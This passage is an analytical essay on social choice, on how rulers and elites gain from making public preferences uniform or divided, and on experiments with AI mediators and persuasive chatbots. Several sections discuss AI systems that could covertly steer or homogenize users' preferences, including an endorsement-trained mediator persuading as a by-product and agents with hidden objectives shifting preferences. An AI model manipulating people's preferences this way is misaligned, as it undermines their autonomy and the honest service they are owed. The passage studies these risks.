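The structure did not appear on the three issues that had already received the most public attention. List and colleagues expected little change there because everyday debate should already have produced the structure. That explanation is only partly convincing. Each issue had three options, and some line always fits at least two-thirds of people who rank three options without ties, so a starting share of 0.751 left plenty of room for it to rise. Among the less knowledgeable participants, the share fell by 0.106 on these issues. For the Australian referendum and an airport in New Haven, the main reason seems to be that a new line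 became the most common in this group while many people kept to the old one.

The figures imply that even after the weekend's discussion, the best line fitted only about 61% of participants on average. The moderators had instructions to steer people neither toward consensus nor away from it. An agent that gains from consensus would have a reason to steer people toward it. This matters because, as Halpern and colleagues note, researchers are now building AI systems to mediate deliberation.

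Simulations suggest that deliberation can also create the irrational group preferences it is supposed to prevent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) let participants be indifferent between options, so single-peaked preferences are no longer enough for coherent group choices. Single-plateaued preferences, which allow several options to tie for first place, still make such choices possible. Rational deliberation tended to bring simulated groups closer to single-plateaued preferences. But when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, deliberation tended to produce irrational group preferences, whether or not they had come to agree on what the question was about.

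### How people would respond if they knew

In the passage about fixed values, Arrow also says he is ignoring the "game aspects" of social choice, such as the possibility that people misreport what they want. If an agent can change preferences, people can also lie about how hard they are to persuade.

Suppose first that the agent closes the gate at the mean of the hours the residents request. If four honestly ask for 22:00 and the fifth for 02:00, the gate closes at 22:48. If the fifth resident instead asks for 06:00, the latest hour allowed, it closes at 23:36. Her neighbors can respond by each asking for 20:00, which brings the mean back to 22:00. Nobody can then do better by changing their own request, and the fifth resident is worse off than if everyone had been honest. If the agent treated these requests as honest, it would calculate a total squared distance of 80, compared with 12.8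 for the honest ones. Exaggeration makes the group look more divided than it is, and so makes homogenizing look more worthwhile.

Choosing the median removes the reason to exaggerate, since the gate closes at 22:00 whether the fifth resident asks for 02:00 or 06:00. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that single-peaked preferences make truthful voting possible. But the median rule governs only which hour the agent picks, and people still have a reason to seem stubborn if the agent may later try to change what they want.

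A resident who is outnumbered also has to seem more stubborn to avoid being persuaded. With a discount factor of 0.9, complete agreement is worth 36 points to an agent that sums plain distances. The fifth resident is safe from persuasion only if changing her preference appears to use up more than 9 points an hour, while her four neighbors are safe if changing each of theirs appears to use up more than 2.25.

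If everyone seemed stubborn enough, the agent would leave them all alone. Feigned stubbornness might not last, though, because the agent can watch how people respond to its messages. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned from users' replies in much the same way. People who feign stubbornness convincingly also miss useful information. A resident who ignores everything the caretaker tells her won't learn that the last bus now leaves at 21:50. And if people who pretend to be closed-minded become so, their discussions may start to resemble the biased ones that Rafiee Rad and Roy simulated.

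### Averaging and the minority

The fifth resident's failed exaggeration has a close counterpart in a proposal for self-driving cars. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A team that included several of the same researchers then proposed describing each participant's preferences as weights on features of the outcome. The weights would be averaged, and the car would choose whichever outcome scored higher. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes this method for a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same preferences.

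They treat each list of weights as an arrow, because only its direction affects the car's choices. If the two groups' arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes. If the arrows point in opposite directions, they disagree about every pair. Let α be the minority's share of the population and φ the angle between the arrows. The averaged arrow then lies at an angle θ from the majority's, where

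tan θ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority wins a fraction θ/φ of the disputed cases. With honest reports, a minority of one-fifth wins about 15.6% of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, and only 6% when they are 150 degrees apart. The further the minority's preferences are from the majority's, the less it gets.

The minority does even worse when groups report strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own report the other way so that the average matches what the majority truly wants. The minority therefore loses every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which each group reports a definite arrow and neither gains by changing it. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people need not conspire to do this if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. No stable outcome exists when the groups are close in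 size and want nearly opposite things. For a minority of one-fifth, this happens only if the groups' true arrows are at least about 165.5 degrees apart.

The model is deliberately simple. Real groups disagree internally and know much less about one another. The model also keeps people's true preferences fixed, so it shows how a minority can lose its influence before anyone tries to change its mind. An agent that relied on such reported preferences would see little reason to accommodate the minority, and persuading its members might be the only way left to satisfy them.

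Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's reason to lie, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which applies the preferences of one randomly chosen person to everybody, also gives people no reason to lie, and it lets a minority of one-fifth get its way a fifth of the time. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance. In the square, random dictatorship is the lottery that keeps the gate open until 02:00 on one night in five and averages 43.6 points. Complete agreement would then add 6.4 points, compared with 4 when the gate always closes at 22:00, so the procedure that treats the fifth resident more fairly also gives the agent more to gain by changing her mind.

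## When rulers gain from agreement and when from division

In 1860 French was a foreign language to half of all French children, and at most one Italian in ten spoke what became Italian. *Nation Building* (Alesina and Reich, 2013) describes how both states then made schooling compulsory and pushed local languages out of classrooms, and how Italy sent conscripts to serve far from home so that they would mix. Governments make joint decisions for millions of people, so they can gain from homogenizing preferences, and they are the best-documented agents of this kind. But rulers don't have to care whether the people are satisfied, and some gain more from keeping them divided.

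### Majorities, secure rulers and threatened rulers

In Alesina and Reich's model, people differ in what they want from government, such as the language it uses or the services it provides. Their ideals lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the government occupies one point on it. A person whose ideal is a distance d from the government gets

U = g(1 − a·d) + y − t

where g is the value of a government that suits her perfectly, a is how much distance matters, y is her income and t is her tax. The government can reduce a by a fraction λ, at a cost that rises faster and faster. People can also split into two equal countries. Each country's government would then be closer to its citizens, but only half as many taxpayers would share its fixed cost.

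Homogenizing in this model makes people mind less how far a policy is from their ideal, but leaves the ideal itself unchanged. In the square, the fifth resident would still want 02:00 but would lose less than a point for each hour the gate closed early. Alesina and Reich apply the same formula to roads, a common language and indoctrination. Of these, only indoctrination changes what people want, so a government that homogenizes in the model may have only built a railway.

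Suppose that g is 100, a is 1, and homogenizing by a moderate fraction λ costs each person 50λ² points in tax. A person at distance d from the government gains 100d points per unit of λ, and her tax rises at a rate of 100λ. She wants λ to rise until the two rates are equal, which happens when λ equals d. If the government is in the middle of the line, people at its position want no homogenization and people at either end want 50%. A majority vote settles on 25%, because the median distance from the government is a quarter of the line.

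An agent that maximized everyone's total welfare would also choose 25%, since the average distance is a quarter too. The majority's choice and the one that maximizes total welfare can differ when preferences are less evenly spread. Four of the five residents already get the hour they want, so a majority would refuse to pay anything to change the fifth resident's mind, even when doing so would raise total welfare.

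A secure dictator puts the government at his own ideal, which the model places in the middle of the line. His distance from the government is therefore zero, so he gains nothing by homogenizing people's preferences. He also keeps the country whole, because more taxpayers then share the cost of government.

A dictator's incentives change if he may later live under a democracy. Suppose a government costs 10 points a head when the whole population shares it and 20 when half does. A majority would then vote to split the country, leaving the former dictator on the new border, with a higher tax bill and a government a quarter of the line away. He would be about 33 points worse off. He can prevent the split by homogenizing the population by 36% while he is still in power, because a majority would then prefer to keep the country whole and keep his government. This costs him 6.6 points in tax, so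 it is worthwhile if the chance of democracy is above about one in five.

| Who decides | Government costs 20 points a head | Government costs 10 points a head |
|---|---|---|
| A majority | One country, homogenized by 25% | Two countries, each homogenized by 12.5% |
| A secure ruler | One country, no homogenizing | One country, no homogenizing |
| A ruler who thinks democracy likely | One country, no homogenizing | One country, homogenized by 36% |

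When government is expensive, a democracy keeps the country together, but only because it can homogenize the population. Without that option, 55% of people would vote to split. The threatened ruler can leave homogenizing to the democracy, so he does none himself. In this version of the model, he homogenizes only when he fears losing the country, because disagreement among his subjects doesn't otherwise affect him.

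Alesina and Reich consider a second motive for homogenizing, which is that it can make democracy less likely. People who mind the regime less have less reason to overthrow it. This motive applies even to a dictator who expects to flee or die if he loses power, and so has no interest in what a later democracy would do.

### Who bears the cost

So far the burden of homogenizing has fallen equally on everyone. Alesina and Reich contrast this with "odious" methods, such as repressing a minority's culture, which harm people more the further they are from the government. Suppose the total burden is the same as before, but each person's share is proportional to her distance from the government. The ruler then bears none of it, and someone at the end of the line bears twice the average. In the example above, even a small chance of democracy would be enough to make him homogenize by 36%, which would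 put a burden of 13 points on those furthest away.

Franco's policy in Catalonia fits this description. Committees dismissed teachers who had supported the Catalan cause, and the government brought in 700 teachers from elsewhere in Spain, chosen mainly because they didn't know Catalan. The burden fell on Catalans and hardly at all on the people who had ordered the policy.

Alesina and Reich prove that a dictator always prefers the odious method, whereas a democracy is indifferent between the two. They assume that an indifferent democracy shares the cost. This gives minorities little protection, because the indifference depends on people being spread evenly along the line, so that the median voter pays exactly the average under either method. If most people were close to the government and a few were far away, the median voter would pay less than the average under the odious method, and a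 majority would prefer it. Voting alone would not protect the minority then, though a constitution or a sense of fairness might.

### Schools for threatened regimes

The theory is hard to test directly because nobody has a long record of how alike different populations' preferences were. *Nation-Building and Education* (Alesina, Giuliano and Reich, 2021) instead studies mass primary schooling, which politicians often promoted to make preferences more alike. The author of Italy's 1877 schooling law wanted the masses to be "content to remain in the condition that nature had assigned to them". In England, Parliament gave the vote to skilled workers in 1867 and set up a near-national school system in 1870.

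Evidence from England suggests that governments did not build schools to meet the demands of angry crowds. In the 1830s a royal commission asked English parishes what had caused the recent riots. Of the 526 that replied, many blamed unemployment, low wages or beer shops, and none mentioned education.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Alesina and colleagues compare 172 countries by decade from 1925 to 2004. They count an expansion of schooling whenever primary enrollment per head rose by more than 20% from one decade to the next, which happened in about a quarter of cases. They then ask whether threats to a regime in one decade predict an expansion in the next, and whether this relationship is stronger in autocracies.

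| Threat in the previous decade | Estimated effect on the chance of an expansion, autocracies | Same, other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutions and attempted revolutions | +0.220 | −0.005 |
| Government crises | +0.044 | −0.117 |

Revolutions support the theory fairly well, since they preceded school expansions in autocracies and made almost no difference in other regimes. Government crises support it much less. The gap between autocracies and other regimes after a crisis is not statistically significant at the 20% level, and most of it comes from other regimes expanding schools less. Iritani (2021), in *Why Some Dictators Build Schools — and Others Don’t*, reports that the researchers also used data on the leaders of 188 countries, and that mass schooling came mainly in the decades before democracy.

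The same pattern could have another cause. Paglayan argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that states turn to mass schooling when mass violence frightens their elites, who want schools to teach obedience. If so, revolutions would come before mass schooling whether or not anyone expected democracy. Enrollment figures also can't show that pupils came to want what their rulers wanted.

### Whether schooling changes what people want

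China provided an unusually clean test because its provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who started high school a year apart could therefore study different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students who started before and after the switch in each province, and used provinces that did not switch in those years to account for other changes over time.

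Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets, all as the government intended. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* estimates that their beliefs about democracy in China shifted by about 25% of a standard deviation. Having parents in the Communist Party made a difference of only 10% of a standard deviation. But the books had no clear effect on national identity, and students became less supportive of environmental protection, though the government had wanted to promote it.

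In the survey, students' average opinion moved toward the government, which is different from students agreeing more with one another. On a five-point scale of trust in local government, for example, the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points, while 1, 2 and 3 became less common. A ruler with a fixed position gains from such a shift even if the students' views stay as varied as before.

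Other attempts have pushed people apart. After the First World War, Ohio and Indiana banned German from elementary schools, while neighboring Michigan and Kentucky did not. *Backlash* (Fouka 2016) compares people who had lived near these state borders and were at school during the ban with older cohorts. Children of German immigrants who experienced the ban were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more German names, a difference equivalent to choosing Adelbert over Ted.

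The reaction was weaker or reversed among children with only one German parent. The ban therefore had no clear assimilating effect on average, but it widened the gap between these children and those with two German parents. The reaction was also stronger in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population. Fouka's explanation is that parents there made more effort themselves because they couldn't rely on their children's friends to pass on German culture.

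This is a serious problem for an agent that scores squared distances and so starts with the people furthest from everyone else. Those people may be the most likely to react by moving further away, which would leave more disagreement than before.

Language policy has nevertheless worked elsewhere. Fouka (2023) counts nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia as successes, but cites studies that found no effect in the early twentieth-century United States. In France, an 1833 law required municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants to provide schools teaching in French. Guillaume Blanc and Masahiro Kubo compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold. They found, according to *Nation Building and AI* (Fouka and Reich 2024), that the law made local speech much more uniform and strengthened national identification into the second half of the twentieth century.

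Fouka and Reich suggest several reasons for the different outcomes. Backlash is more likely when people's existing identity is strong or far from the one the state promotes, and when enforcement is lax. It is less likely when people have something to gain. A French villager who learned the national language could get a job in the state administration, whereas a German-American child lost a language and received little in return. This suggests that how hard people are to persuade depends partly on what the agent offers them.

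Teachers can also obstruct a government's plans. In the 1970s, a Finnish municipality tried Marxist-Leninist lessons on fifth-graders, but teachers' opposition kept the material out of ninth-grade classes. Fouka and Reich expect AI to weaken this check, because a ministry could produce tailored lessons centrally and rely less on teachers. They add that tailored lessons might undermine the shared experience through which schools make people alike.

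### An elite that needs only a majority

The rulers in these models care how far people are from the government, whereas the elite in Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (2025) cares only whether a policy has enough support to go ahead. There are two policies, and chance determines which one the elite wants in each period. The elite gets a fixed benefit if at least half the public supports that policy, and it can pay to change how many people support each one. Changing many minds at once costs disproportionately more than changing a few.

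Suppose the benefit is 10 points, and the elite loses 1 point by shifting 10% of the public, 4 by shifting 20% and 9 by shifting 30%. 80% of people support the policy the elite wants, but there is an even chance that it will want the other one next year. If it leaves opinion alone, it may have to shift 30% of the public next year, for an average loss of 4.5 points. If it first lowers support to 70%, it loses 1 point now and has an even chance of losing 4 next year, for an average total of 3. So the elite turns some supporters of its current policy against it.

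Kunievsky proves that a single elite, over any number of periods, either leaves opinion where it is or moves it toward an even split, and that once opinion is evenly split, it stays there. Kunievsky calls an even split maximal polarization, though an evenly divided public need not be hostile.

Cheaper persuasion speeds up the move toward division. If 90% of people supported the current policy, the elite in the example would leave them alone, because the cost of preparing for a change would slightly outweigh the risk of losing the policy. If persuasion cost half as much, the elite would lower support to about 77%. Kunievsky expects AI to reduce persuasion costs and so hasten this move.

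The effect also depends on how likely the elite is to change its mind. If 80% of people support its policy, the elite lowers support to about 77% when the chance of a change is 10%, and to 70% when the chance is 50%. If it were certain never to change its mind, it would have no reason to lower support. Governments usually keep their main aims for years, so they should have less incentive to divide opinion on those aims than on matters where they expect to reverse themselves.

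The model also assumes that weakening support costs the same as building it. A government caught arguing against its own policy might lose its supporters' trust as well as their agreement, which would make an even split less attractive.

### When two elites compete

Competition can reverse the result. In Kunievsky's second model, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is dangerous for the elite in power, because the rival can win a majority by changing only a few minds. Each elite therefore has a reason to build a majority so large that the rival won't find it worthwhile to overturn it.

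In the example, a rival that moves last would spend up to 10 points to get its policy, enough to shift about 32% of the public, so support of 82% is safe. An elite that inherits 70% support can reach that level for about 1.4 points. If the elite has an even chance of still wanting the same policy next period, this protection is worth 5 points on average, so the elite makes people agree more.

When elites compete, cheaper persuasion at first means that a ruler needs more public agreement to be safe from a rival. If costs halve, the rival can shift about 45% of the public, so the ruler needs 95% support. If costs fall below two-fifths of their original level, the rival can overturn even unanimous support. Similarly, in Kunievsky's long-horizon simulations, societies can stay cohesive when persuasion is expensive, but opinion converges on an even split when it is very cheap.

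### Dividing people so that they can't resist

Rulers may also want division because a united people is harder to control. In an extension of Alesina and Reich's model, people who share a language and goals find it easier to organize a revolt, and a ruler can spend resources to make differences matter more. He does this when the threat to his rule is low, since division helps keep it low. When the threat is high, he homogenizes the population instead, because he worries more about the country breaking up under a democracy.

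Britain's elite may have switched from divide and rule to nationalism. Alesina and colleagues cite the historian Linda Colley, who argues that divide and rule seemed more attractive until the 1870s, when the vote was spreading and schooling became compulsory.

Colonial rulers have an even stronger reason to divide. They expect to leave if they lose power, so they don't care whether the country later holds together. In Zambia, the British left education mostly to missionaries, and colonial rule sharpened regional and linguistic differences. After independence in 1964, the new government adopted the motto "One Zambia, One Nation" and made English the official language.

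However, the absence of colonial schools is weak evidence of a strategy to divide people. In the same model, a secure ruler who never thinks about division also builds no schools, because he gains nothing from them. Deliberate policies of separation, which historians have documented in British India, are better evidence.

A colonial ruler wants groups that can't cooperate, even if each group is large and its opinions never change. The elite in Kunievsky's model instead wants opinion close to the point where a small push creates a new majority. This elite would gain nothing from two hostile camps of equal size if nobody in either camp could be persuaded to switch.

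### What makes agreement or division pay

Whether an agent pushes people toward agreement or division depends mostly on whether its objective counts every increase in their satisfaction or only requires satisfying a majority, and on whether it knows what it will want to do later.

| | The agent knows what it will want | The agent is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction counts by degrees | Agreement | Agreement on a middle position, if large misses count for more |
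| Only a majority counts | A bare majority, with no gain from going further | An even split |

An agent with stable aims gains from agreement if it maximizes the sum of people's satisfactions, for the reason given in the variance argument. If it needs only a majority, it has no reason to divide its supporters.

Uncertainty alone doesn't give the agent a reason to divide people. Suppose the gate will close at 22:00 on half the nights and at 02:00 on the rest, whatever the residents want, and dissatisfaction is the square of the distance in hours. A resident who wants 22:00 or 02:00 has an average dissatisfaction of 8, while one who wants midnight has 4, so the agent would try to make everyone want midnight. If dissatisfaction is instead the distance itself, it averages 2 for all residents whose ideals lie between 22:00 and 02:00, and the agent gains nothing by making them agree.

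Rulers gain from division when uncertainty and a majority threshold occur together, because they can then use people near the threshold to form a majority for either side. The same government may have reason to make citizens' wants more alike, so that they are satisfied with its schools and courts, and to keep them divided on a policy for which it needs a narrow majority and which it expects to reverse.

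## How far AI systems have moved people toward agreement

An AI system that talks with the people it serves might change what they want in an hour, at far less expense than schools or military service, which take years. Several experiments with real participants provide evidence on whether AI can change preferences, and whether it can do so cheaply enough to give an agent the incentive to homogenize them.

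### A machine that writes for a divided group

The closest real case is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five.

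Each participant privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 statements on behalf of the group. A smaller model predicts from each person's paragraph how they would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several statements, which participants rank and then criticize. It writes new versions in response, and the participants rank those too. One question takes about 15 minutes.

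The final statement is a joint decision, because everyone in the group gets the same text. The researchers trained the machine to maximize endorsement, which it could do by fitting the text to people's existing opinions or by changing those opinions. It chooses a statement based only on how people will rank the current drafts. It doesn't plan for what they will think later, unlike the advocacy group in the model that David Parkes, who also worked on the machine, had built with Procaccia. But people rank a statement only after reading it, so training on their rankings could still favor statements that persuade.

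To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for every statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. The mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage, so it doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since people can give a better statement more support without changing their opinions.

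### How much the groups converged

Participants also reported their positions before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by up to 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one 40-point rise in every five discussions. In the first of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

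When another 372 participants only read and rated the opinions others in their group had written, without seeing a group statement, their agreement did not change. The effect may come from private mediation in general, whether the mediator is a human or an AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement.

The agreement score is also an imperfect measure of homogenizing because it records only which side people are on. Suppose four people somewhat agree with a proposal and a fifth somewhat disagrees. If all five move two steps up the seven-point scale, the four now strongly agree and the fifth somewhat agrees. The score rises from 60 to 100, but their positions are as far apart as before. This shift would help an agent seeking support for that proposal, but not one that could choose any policy along the scale.

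Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Some may have chosen it only because it was better written. The second survey came immediately after the discussions, so it didn't measure whether the changes lasted.

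### Who moved, and toward whom

More people moved toward the majority than away from it. Majorities grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, depending on the sample, and minorities grew in 20 to 26%. If people had changed sides at random, minorities would have grown more often than majorities, because more people would have left the larger side than the smaller one.

The statements, however, moved toward the minority's opinions after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place opinions and statements on a line from disagreement to agreement, and estimated how much weight the statements gave each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, about what they would have in an average of everyone's positions. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

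The machine adjusted its decision toward the dissenters, but on balance people moved toward the majority's position. Dissenters may have moved because the text accommodated their views, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The slant of the statements doesn't explain the shift, because groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not clearly move further toward the majority.

The more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more her later position reflected what the others in her group had thought at the start. If statements that people endorse also bring them together, a system trained only to win endorsement could homogenize its users as a by-product. But people who are ready to compromise may be more likely both to endorse a shared statement and to change their positions, which could produce the same correlation even if the statement didn't influence them.

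The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed the same nine questions in small groups over three weeks. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five questions opinion shifted the same way across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, which may have left the 200 participants more evenly split overall, even though agreement rose within their small groups.

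### Objections to aiming for consensus

Some critics object to the goal of consensus more than to the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and doesn't argue that discussion should aim at it. The same paper describes Palomo Hernández's view that choosing what to optimize, which data to train on and how to combine opinions already builds in a theory of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

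The machine's developers respond that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that participants may endorse it because they think the process was fair. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that a statement could take the form "we agree on this but disagree on that", and rejects using AI to manipulate people into agreement. It also reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, but people don't always notice what has influenced them. A training target that counts only endorsement would also rate an honest account of a disagreement and successful persuasion equally if both won the same support.

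Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that maximizing endorsement among thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time. Participants could inspect the statement at each level. But an opinion held by 100 residents, one at each table, might disappear at the first level. The machine's predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English, in which case their views would count for less.

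### What an hour of agreement costs

The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, whereas the human mediators needed several minutes. Most of the time still required is the participants'. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that, even with AI mediation, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

The results allow a rough estimate of the persuasion cost. Five people who each spend 15 minutes on a question spend 75 minutes in total. If agreement rises by the equivalent of one person changing sides in every five discussions, each change takes a little over six hours of participants' time, or about $125 at a wage of $20 an hour. The estimate is crude because the machine was not designed to change anyone's mind and the same hours also produced the group statements.

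Paying people to take part would be expensive for a matter as small as a closing hour, but a chatbot that people already consult for their own reasons doesn't have to pay for their attention.

### When the chatbot gives way

Some experiments have found it harder to change people's minds one at a time than this would suggest. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 American adults and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. Others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, an OpenAI model instructed to take the opposite side. In half the debates, the chatbot also received personal information, such as the participant's age, occupation and initial argument.

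The table shows how far positions changed, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

| What the participant did | Average change in the person's position | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed statement | 0.75 | None |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbot's position shifted much more than the participants' did. In the standard group, the gap between the chatbot and participants fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot moved toward them. Participants noticed some of this shift but underestimated it.

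Jiang, Guo and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted. That fairly describes what debating added, since the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. But even people who only read a statement changed their answers by three-quarters of a point on average. This figure counts every change, including careless ones and moves away from the opposing argument, so it doesn't measure persuasion. With just over 80 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the standard chatbot could have added almost half a point. Newer models may argue better than GPT-4o did, or maintain their position longer.

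Some people and some opinions seem easier to move than others. Six people who debated the personalized chatbot ended up trading positions with it, compared with one in the standard group. Jiang, Guo and colleagues also cite decades of research showing that weakly held attitudes change fairly easily, while beliefs tied to identity or morality resist persuasion. The lack of movement on Brexit fits this pattern. An agent choosing whom to persuade might therefore learn more from how much an issue matters to someone than from how far her view is from the majority's.

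Other conversations with AI have had larger or more lasting effects. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, cite experiments in which personal dialogues, where the AI mostly gave people reasoning and evidence to evaluate, durably reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. But correcting a false belief need not change what a person cares about. The earlier trial in which agents with hidden objectives shifted participants' preferences is closer to what the argument requires.

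A chatbot that gives way to each user, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, doesn't bring users together. When it has to make one decision for two people who disagree, it can't give way to both, so it has more reason to change what one of them wants. The debates with GPT-4o did not include this pressure, so their results may be weak evidence of how a system under it would behave.

### Questions before a group discussion

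An AI system can also affect a discussion without arguing for anything. Li, Qian and colleagues assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking with an AI, writing their thoughts in response to fixed questions, or watching an unrelated video. The AI had instructions to stay neutral and ask questions to help people examine what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason.

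| Preparation | People who changed their rating during preparation | Total change by the end | Narrowing of the group's widest gap during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with AI | 30.1% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Written reflection | 23.0% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The last two columns are in points on a seven-point scale. People changed their positions by about the same amount in all three conditions, but those who talked with the AI made more of that change before meeting their group. The widest gap within a group narrowed most after AI reflection. Each of the three figures for narrowing is statistically significant by itself, but this doesn't show that they differ from one another. Even if they do, the gap narrowed about two-thirds as much in groups that watched the video as in groups that used the AI, so most of the narrowing probably came from people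 talking to one another.

The conversations with AI improved the quality of the discussions, as scored by a language model on measures such as justification and respect for counterarguments. About 62% of groups in that condition scored above the median group that had watched the video, and the benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. Written reflection had no clear effect on quality and left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. The AI also made people more empathetic toward their opponents than written reflection did. Li and colleagues don't treat changes of opinion as good or bad in themselves, and they see the equal totals of opinion change as a sign that the AI did not steer people. Equal totals can't rule out steering, because two people can move the same distance in different directions. But average opinion also moved in the same direction in all three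 conditions, which supports their interpretation.

### Support that leaves the decision unchanged

AI assistance for people in the minority has had mixed results. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI posted its own arguments against the emerging consensus. In a third set of groups, the AI also rewrote the junior member's private messages and posted them as its own.

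The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalized and more satisfied. When it also relayed the juniors' messages, they took part more but felt less satisfied and less safe speaking up. The seniors discounted messages they thought came from a machine, so the juniors saw their views ignored and got no credit for them.

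The experiment had only 24 groups, so it gives a rough indication at best. It does suggest that an agent could raise its score more easily by having someone argue the dissenters' side than by changing the decision or anyone's preferences. If people report more satisfaction when somebody argues their side, a dissenter may give a higher rating to a decision she still opposes.

### Groups of simulated people

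Simulations can run far more discussions than experiments with people. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing the human participants. Over several rounds, each simulated person heard another's opinion and, in most versions, also consulted an AI. The AI had instructions to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and sometimes received the person's profile or their latest answer.

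Grisold and Schneider compared average ratings, on a five-point scale, in discussions with and without an AI. In groups with varied members, a neutral AI that knew nothing about the person changed the average by 0.07 points. An AI that disagreed changed it by 0.12 without the person's profile and by 0.21 with it. In groups of similar people, the neutral AI changed the average by 0.12, apparently by moderating the extreme opinions that such groups tend to reach on their own.

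If one neutral assistant advised many like-minded groups at opposite extremes, it could pull them all toward the same middle without trying to persuade anyone. Grisold and Schneider suggest that regulators might require companies to tell their models to be neutral, to counteract extremism. Such a rule would be a single decision for all of a model's users. However, the simulation measured how far average opinion moved, not whether people ended up closer together.

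The simulated participants may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. Giving the AI a personal profile substantially increased its influence in the simulation, whereas personalization made little difference to the people who debated GPT-4o. The two projects measured different things, but the contrast is a reason for caution. A language model playing a person may respond to a tailored argument more readily than the person would, and it has no friends, job or past to keep its views stable.

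### Outputs that converge while preferences stay the same

What people produce with AI can become more alike even if nobody's preferences change. The model in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, in which users weigh the effort of explaining what they want against the quality of the fit, shows how this happens. Let μ be the average taste in the population and s the taste that a user's message conveys. The AI knows that messages are imprecise, so it combines the message with what it knows about people in general:

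output = μ + w(s − μ), where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of tastes in the population and τ² is the variance of the noise in the message. A vague message has a large τ², which makes w small and the output close to average. w equals 1 only if the message is perfectly precise, which in the model takes infinite effort. So every user whose taste isn't exactly average gets, on average, something more ordinary than she wanted.

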